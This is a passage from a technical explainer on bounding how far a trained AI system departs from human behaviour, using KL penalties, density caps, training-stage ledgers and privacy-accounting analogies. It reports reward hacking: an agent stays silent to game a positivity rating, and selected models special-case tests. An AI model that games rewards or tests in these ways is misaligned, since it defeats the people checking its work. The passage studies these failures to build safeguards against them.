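Their main theorem implies that more data barely helps an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable hypothesis about the demonstrators and favors those with short programs. For any hypothesis, there is a variant that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then starts maximizing reward. If the variant's program is 20 bits longer, it begins with about a millionth of the original's weight. Evidence from before the event can't reduce that fraction, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions until then. Once the event happens, a policy can switch to maximizing reward while adding at most 20 bits, or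 13.9 nats, to its KL divergence from the imitator.

This holds however careful the demonstrators were. The KL divergence required rises only as simple unprecedented events become harder to find, which Cohen and colleagues prove happens more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Because the reward is imperfect, they treat near-maximal reward as a sign of danger, so a KL limit that allows it is too loose.

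A density cap does better in this example. The company's two later stages have a combined cap of 160, so a variant with a millionth of the imitator's weight could govern at most about 0.015% of its behavior. If no human would ever act as the variant does, the ratio to human behavior is still infinite, but the probability stays small.

Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral 8x7B. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward was another model's rating of how positive the student's replies were. The researchers limited the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens. The agents learned to say nothing so that the student would also say nothing, since an empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward.

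Most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns. After several silences, Mixtral assigns a high probability to more silence, so continuing adds little divergence. GPT-3.5-turbo rated Mixtral's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons, and better than the 20-nat agent's in 89%. Behavior within 10 nats of real teachers should appear in at least about one teacher in 22,000 (e¹⁰). Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that many would answer a hesitant student with repeated silence, so the agent was probably more than 10 nats from the people whose writing Mixtral was trained on.

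In longer conversations with the same total limit, silence was at least as common, even though the average KL divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that developers watch the total KL divergence instead of the per-token average. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, because silence is simple for reasons other than maximizing reward, and an ideal Bayesian imitator is impossible to build.

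Their remedy is a "pessimistic" imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it. If three plausible hypotheses give an action probabilities of 2%, 0.1% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. The probabilities then sum to less than one, and the agent uses the remainder to ask a person for help. As long as the true description of the demonstrators is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than they do. A KL limit or density cap relative to the imitator therefore also holds relative to human behavior. But nobody knows how to compute the imitator efficiently, and the agent would often ask for help if its plausible hypotheses often assigned different probabilities.

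*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the requirement to stay close to a base model. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's model of the world also allows a reward of −L, a large loss. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a novel plan and much to lose. It hands control to a trusted mentor whenever the value it predicts falls to −1 or below. With L = 99, a 2% chance of a lasting loss is enough to trigger the handover, even if every other outcome would earn the maximum reward.

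The agent also follows a mentor at random times that become rarer, and eventually it performs about as well as its best mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the part of the agent that maximizes reward never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has. This guarantee depends on the mentors instead of the base distribution, and it covers only events with a short description. Like the pessimistic imitator, the agent is a theoretical ideal that no computer can run exactly.

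### Whether a KL penalty amounts to quantilization

Forum discussions include two opposing views of ordinary KL-regularized training. According to one, a KL penalty toward the pretrained model is a more elegant form of quantilization, which the field adopted by accident because models otherwise produced nonsense. In this view, developers lose the protection if they train in many stages and measure each stage's divergence from the previous one. According to the other, the penalty keeps sentences natural but hardly restrains long-term plans, so a model could write pages of fluent prose that lead to blatant reward hacking.

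The first view is partly right about a single stage. Korbak and colleagues show that the optimum is an exponential tilt, not a hard cut. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the tilt's density ratio is at most exp(1/β), so the cost bound still applies. A β of about 0.155 gives the same cap of 640 as the company's pipeline. At β = 0.1 the cap is about 22,000, so a one-in-a-million event has a probability of at most about 2.2%. But if training stops short of the optimum, the designer may know only that the KL divergence is at most 10 nats, and that bound allows the same event up to 77% of the time. At β = 0.0001, as in some of the training runs described earlier, the cap is e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is too large to rule out anything of practical interest.

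Its claim about staged references is right in practice but too strong in theory. Two ideal stages at β = 0.155 can together multiply an event's probability by at most about 410,000, so a one-in-a-million event could reach 41%. A third stage removes the limit on that event. The guarantee weakens by a known factor at each stage, so a designer who has a cap for every stage can still calculate how much of it is left. A designer who has only a KL figure for each stage has no guarantee, because the total KL can be arbitrarily larger than the sum of those figures.

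A KL divergence over whole texts covers everything in them, including any plan they carry out, so the second view is mathematically wrong. The limit on rare events applies to plans as well as phrases. At 5.52 nats, a plan with a base probability of one in a million can appear in at most 45% of texts.

In practice, though, the second view usually fits. Unnatural wording adds to the KL divergence at every token, so a drift in style of 0.05 nats per token comes to 50 nats over 1,000 tokens. Adopting a plan that the base model would adopt one time in a million adds at most 13.8 nats in total, if the text then continues as the base model would continue it. A penalty strong enough to keep the prose fluent can therefore still allow the plan. The silent teacher is a small example, since establishing a pattern added to the agent's divergence, but following it then added almost nothing.

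Resetting the reference reduces the penalty on rare plans even further. In the earlier security example, penalties measured from the latest model would apply to only 0.51 nats across the two stages, while a penalty measured from human behavior would apply to 2.26 nats.

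## How a designer can keep account of the total

A log that starts at the latest model would leave out 1.75 of those 2.26 nats. To measure that 1.75, the software company has to build a model of unfiltered human behavior before it throws any records away.

### Keeping a ledger

1. Train a baseline model on all the records, including those the filter will reject, and freeze it. This model stands in for P0.
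2. Save the model at the end of every later stage.
3. Collect a sample of the repairs that customers actually receive, after all selection.
4. Compute each repair's log probability under every saved model, and subtract each model's figure from the next one's. The differences are the log ratios of the training stages, and they add up exactly for each repair.
5. Average the log ratios for each stage. Beside the average, record any cap on the density ratio that the stage has by design, or "none".

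The baseline model requires one extra fine-tuning run. Scoring takes little compute because the models don't have to generate anything. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes sample code for it.

The probability of a repair is harder to calculate if the assistant reasons before writing it, because the probability is then a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to that repair. Engineers can only estimate this sum. They could score the reasoning and the repair together instead, but human records seldom include the reasoning.

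Best-of-n has no saved model from which to compute an output's probability. Beirami and colleagues show that it returns a given output with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the share of the model's outputs that score no higher and G is the share that score strictly lower. Estimating the gap between F and G for one rare repair would take an enormous number of samples. The designer can instead record ln n in the ledger, which is an upper bound on every output's log ratio. When the model often writes the same repair, a tighter bound is available. If it writes a repair with probability p, that repair's density ratio is at most [1 − (1−p)ⁿ]/p, which is the ratio for a top answer. For p = 20% and n = 16, this gives 4.9, compared with the general bound of 16. The average log ratio is at most ln n − (n−1)/n.

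Suppose the company's filter accepts a quarter of the records, and the scores of the surviving repairs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The company then tunes on that score with β = 0.25 and submits the best of 16 by the same score. If every stage works ideally, the ledger looks like this:

| Stage | KL from the stage before (nats) | Log ratio averaged over submitted repairs (nats) | Cap on the density ratio |
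|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 1.39 | 1.39 | 4 |
| Tuning | 0.48 | 1.34 | 55 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 16 |
| Total | 3.70 | 4.56 | about 3,500 |

(The totals come from unrounded figures.) The tuning row changes most between the two KL columns, because best-of-16 picks the repairs that tuning had already made more likely.

The cap of 55 is exp(1/β), which holds only for an ideal tilt. If training didn't reach that ideal, the entry should be "none", and the whole pipeline has no cap either. The company can partly make up for the missing cap by testing for specific harms, although testing, unlike a cap, covers only harms that someone thought to look for. For example, if the tuned model deletes no tests in 30,000 samples, its true rate of doing so is below about 0.01% with 95% confidence, and best-of-16 can raise that rate to at most 0.16%.

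The filter's row is also accurate only if the model copied the filtered records exactly, so in practice the engineers should enter the trained model's measured log ratio. The ledger also understates the departure for any repair that the baseline model writes more often than people do.

### Three rules for limiting the total

The simplest rule is to anchor one penalty to the baseline model throughout training. Tuning then starts at a KL divergence of K₁ instead of zero, so the earlier limit for a fixed reference becomes

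K₁ + (rise in average reward)/β

With K₁ = 1.39, β = 0.25 and a rise of 0.2, the limit is 2.19 nats. This limit covers the filter and any number of tuning rounds, but not best-of-n or anything else that happens after training.

An anchored penalty can also undo the filter. At the ideal optimum, the model is a tilt of P0 wherever training began, so failing repairs return unless the reward discourages them. Adding a reward of 1 for passing the tests, at β = 0.25, would make 95% of repairs pass, compared with 100% after an ideal filter. The evidence on whether anchoring hurts performance is mixed. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, resets mostly beat a fixed reference on summarization but not on broader instructions.

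A company could instead set a total cap and divide it among the stages. This works for caps on density ratios but not on KL divergences. If the total cap is 1,000, the filter uses a factor of 4 and best-of-16 uses a factor of 16, which leaves a factor of 15.6 for tuning. An ideal tilt stays within that if β is at least 1/ln 15.6, or 0.364. In the ledger example, the tuned model's average score would then be 0.70, compared with 0.95 at β = 0.05. After best-of-16, the difference nearly disappears, with averages of 0.979 and 0.997. The loss in score would be larger if high scores were rare. The bigger problem is that reinforcement learning that stops early has no cap to count against the total, and neither do errors in imitation.

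Rényi accounting falls between KL divergence and a hard cap. If the total Rényi divergence of order α is D, an event with probability ε among people has a probability in the final system of at most

(ε · e^D)^((α−1)/α)

If the total is 5.52 nats of Rényi divergence of order 2, an event that began with a one-in-a-million probability can end with a probability of at most 1.6%. This limit comes from keeping only that event's term in the definition of the divergence. The limit would be 45% if the 5.52 nats were a KL divergence, and 0.025% if they were a maximum log ratio.

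This kind of accounting costs nothing in performance if the company uses it only to keep records. Mroueh gives the Rényi divergence of best-of-n at order α as at most

ln [nᵅ/(α(n−1) + 1)] / (α − 1)

and filters have the same value at every order. Applying the Rényi inequality to the tuning and best-of-16 rows with s = 16, then adding the filter, gives 4.56 nats, the same as the true total to two decimals. But that calculation uses the tuned model's divergence at order 17, which follows from theory only for an ideal tilt. For a real tuned model, nobody could estimate it reliably from samples.

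For most companies, the practical choice is probably an anchored penalty during training and hard caps on whatever comes after it.

### What privacy accounting can teach

Researchers in differential privacy have dealt with a similar bookkeeping problem for two decades. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one person's record changes the log probability of any result by at most ε. So ε limits the maximum log ratio between the probabilities before and after the change, in both directions. A weaker version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, allows the guarantee to fail with a small probability of roughly δ.

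Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, set out two rules for combining algorithms. Under basic composition, the ε values add, and so do the δ values. Under advanced composition, k algorithms with the same ε have a total of

ε(e^ε − 1)k + ε√(2k ln(1/δ))

at the price of an extra failure probability δ. For 100 algorithms with ε = 0.1, basic composition gives 10, while advanced composition gives 6.31 with a failure probability of one in a million.

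The total privacy loss can be lower than the sum of the worst cases because each algorithm adds its own fresh noise. A result therefore sometimes reveals more about the person and sometimes less. The average loss per step is tiny, and the variations around it partly cancel, so over k steps they grow with √k instead of k.

Basic composition from differential privacy also applies to training pipelines, where the caps of successive stages multiply. Advanced composition does not apply, because it relies on random noise partly cancelling across steps, and repeated optimization has no such noise. Suppose 100 filters in a row each keep the top 90.5% of what remains, ranked by the same score. Each filter adds about 0.1 nats to the log ratio of every survivor, for a total of about 10 nats. Advanced composition would give 6.31 nats (at δ = 10⁻⁶), which is too low.

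The same contrast appears in Gaussian differential privacy. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, describe its parameter μ using two bell curves that are as hard to tell apart as the algorithm's results on the two datasets. μ is the distance between the curves in standard deviations. Algorithms with parameters μ₁ and μ₂ have a combined parameter of √(μ₁² + μ₂²). Two steps with μ = 2, or 2 nats each, therefore combine to μ = √8, or 4 nats, whereas two Gaussian tilts of 2 nats each on the same reward combine to 8 nats.

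Privacy guarantees also still hold after any further processing of the results, because the same processing applies whichever dataset the algorithm used. In a pipeline, however, best-of-16 applies only to the model's repairs, not the programmers', so it increases the difference between them.

### Budgets that change along the way

Engineers rarely plan every stage in advance. For example, they may raise n from 4 to 16 after seeing disappointing scores from tuning. Rogers and colleagues study the equivalent problem in privacy, where an analyst chooses each ε after seeing earlier results. They define a privacy filter (unrelated to a data filter), which halts the analysis before it exceeds a preset budget. They also define a privacy odometer, which has no preset budget and gives a running upper bound on the privacy loss.

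Adding up the ε values actually used works for both filters and odometers, but putting them into the advanced composition formula does not, because an analyst could keep asking questions until the noise happened to reveal an unusual amount, and then stop. Rogers and colleagues construct a valid filter that matches advanced composition up to constant factors. They also prove that an odometer must sometimes be looser, because its bound has to hold wherever the analyst stops. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) later gave a filter that matches advanced composition, including the constants.

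More detailed accounting can fail when choices are adaptive. Regehr and colleagues and, independently, Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026), in *f-Differential Privacy Filters*, studied a filter that tracks the full distribution of privacy losses instead of a single number. If each of two possible next queries reveals more than the other in different circumstances, an analyst who uses an earlier result to choose between them can learn more than the accounting for either query allows. Regehr and colleagues prove that for (ε, δ) budgets this worsens both parameters by at most a factor that grows slowly. Rényi budgets don't have this problem in privacy, but in a pipeline they don't simply add.

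As with basic composition, the product of the company's density caps is valid even if engineers choose later stages after seeing the results of earlier ones, because each cap holds for every output with certainty. One running sum of maximum log ratios can therefore serve as both the odometer and the filter. Before adding a stage, the engineers check whether the new sum would exceed ln 1,000.

### What measurement can miss

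Engineers estimate KL divergence from sampled text. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two estimators that are common in reinforcement learning. K1 is the plain log ratio that the ledger uses, and K3 is the x − ln x − 1 estimator from the NVIDIA team's training runs. Both give the right KL divergence on average, and K3 usually varies less. K1 is better for a ledger because its values for each output add along the chain, while K3's do not.

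For training, it also matters where the estimate enters the calculation. A developer can subtract it from the reward or add it to the loss, the quantity that training directly minimizes. Shah and colleagues show that only K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient on average:

| Estimator | Place | Gradient | Training when sampling from the current model |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct on average | Stable |
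| K1 | Loss | Zero on average | Sometimes unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | Biased | Stable |

They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, and correct gradients gave better results both on mathematics and on other tasks.

Popular methods put K3 in the loss. On average, its gradient reduces a token-by-token KL divergence with the two models swapped. Like the loss in supervised fine-tuning, that divergence barely penalizes a model for adding things the reference model would almost never write. A KL penalty in the training code may therefore give less protection against strange new behavior than a developer would expect from the formula.

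Even a correct average can hide the changes that matter. *Sparse but Critical* uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that never exceeds ln 2, to compare Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. The distribution stayed almost the same at more than 98% of token positions when the training method was SimpleRL, and at more than 83% when it was DAPO.

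The few changed positions accounted for most of the improvement. On the AIME 2024 competition, the original model solved about 8% of problems and the SimpleRL model about 25%. The original model also reached about 25% when it took fewer than 4% of its tokens from the SimpleRL model, at the points where the two differed most. When the SimpleRL model took about 5% of its tokens from the original, it fell back to about 8%.

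In a 1,000-token repair, one token that has become 1,000 times as likely adds only 0.007 nats to the average per token. A ledger should therefore include each text's total and its largest single-token log ratios, with their positions, so that reviewers can read the repair at those points.

A designer who has only human records, and no baseline model, faces a stricter limit on measuring the total. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that, without assumptions about the distributions, N samples can't reliably show that a KL divergence is above ln N. This holds even if the assistant's distribution P is known exactly and only P0 has to be sampled.

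The proof uses a second population of programmers who behave like the first, except that each of their repairs has a 1/N chance of coming from P instead. No repair is more than N times as likely under P as in this second population, so the KL divergence of P from it is at most ln N. But with probability at least 1/4, a sample of N repairs from the second population contains none drawn from P, and it is then indistinguishable from a sample from the first. A method that rarely overestimates the divergence for the second population must therefore rarely give more than ln N for the first. With 50 human repairs of one bug, the limit is 3.9 nats.

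For safety, the company would rather show that the departure is small, but it can't do that from records alone either. Suppose the assistant sometimes writes a kind of repair that fewer than one programmer in N would write. A sample of N human repairs will often contain none, so the company can't tell whether programmers write such repairs rarely or never. If they never do, the KL divergence is infinite.

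The ledger avoids both problems by using the baseline model's explicit probabilities. However, it measures distance from the baseline model, and nobody can check that model's accuracy on rare repairs with the same records. Density caps avoid the problem more completely because they follow from how a stage works, not from samples.

### Selection that nobody records

Developers also choose among checkpoints, random seeds, training settings and prompts, and rerun failed attempts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes having several candidate models as very common for developers, and notes that leaderboard scores can sway the choice among them. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) cites evidence that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release and published the best.

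Choosing the best of m runs adds at most ln m to the maximum log ratio. Suppose each training run produces a model at random from some distribution of possible models. The chosen model can belong to a given group only if at least one of the m runs produced a model in that group, and the chance of this is at most m times the chance for a single run. Averaging the models' outputs over the luck of training then gives

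P_chosen(x) ≤ m · P_single(x)

where P_single is the output distribution of a single run, averaged in the same way. For 27 variants, ln m is 3.30 nats, more than for a 10% quantilizer. (If the runs use different settings, P_single is the average across them.)

Suppose one training run in 100 produces a model that special-cases the tests in half of its repairs, and the other runs never do this. The average rate is 0.5%. If such models score highest, choosing the best of 20 runs raises the average to 9.1%, close to the limit of 10%. That average combines an 18% chance that the company releases a model that special-cases the tests in half of its repairs with an 82% chance that it releases one that never does.

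If every run is individually capped at M, the chosen model is too, so choosing among them adds nothing. The extra ln m matters when the company knows only how runs behave on average, which is usually the case with reinforcement learning.

The bound holds even if the runs resemble one another, although similar runs usually add less. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, entering identical checkpoints more than once raised the best score, even though choosing among identical models doesn't change behavior. Yang and Chen calculate that in their scenarios, 27 related variants count as 5 to 19 independent ones for judging whether a leaderboard lead is real. The bound is less useful if engineers design each new run in response to earlier scores, because the average run may then already be far from an ordinary one. Yang and Chen also exclude that case from their guarantees.

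Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, say that people often entirely ignore the privacy loss from this kind of selection, and *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) makes the same complaint. If each run has privacy loss ε, publishing the best of m runs can bring the total to almost mε when m is fixed. If the number of runs is random, the total can fall to 2ε for a suitable distribution. But randomizing the number of runs doesn't help here, because if the number is chosen independently of the results, the bound on the density ratio is the average number of runs.

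Scoring the chosen model's outputs against the baseline model captures the average effect of choosing among checkpoints and seeds. It misses what happens when the system is in use, unless engineers include those steps in the probabilities. If the assistant retries up to m times until its tests pass, and a single attempt passes with probability a, passing repairs become

[1 − (1−a)ᵐ]/a

times as likely, which is 11.2 for a = 5% and m = 16.

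Sampling settings can matter even more. At each step, many systems keep only the most likely tokens that together have, say, 95% of the probability. This can make each remaining token up to 1/0.95 times as likely, so over 500 tokens the maximum log ratio could reach 25.6 nats.

The company should therefore count its attempts as it goes. If it trains with 5 seeds, saves 8 checkpoints from each, and tries 10 prompts with each checkpoint, it is choosing among 400 candidates, which is 5.99 nats. If the rest of the pipeline can multiply an event's probability by at most 1,000, adding this choice raises the limit to 400,000, so a one-in-a-million event could reach a probability of 40%.

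If nobody counted the attempts, the company can borrow an idea from Yang and Chen, who calculate how many unrecorded attempts there could be before a claim no longer holds, rather than guess how many there were. With a cap of 1,000, the probability of a one-in-a-million event stays at or below 1% for up to ten unrecorded attempts.
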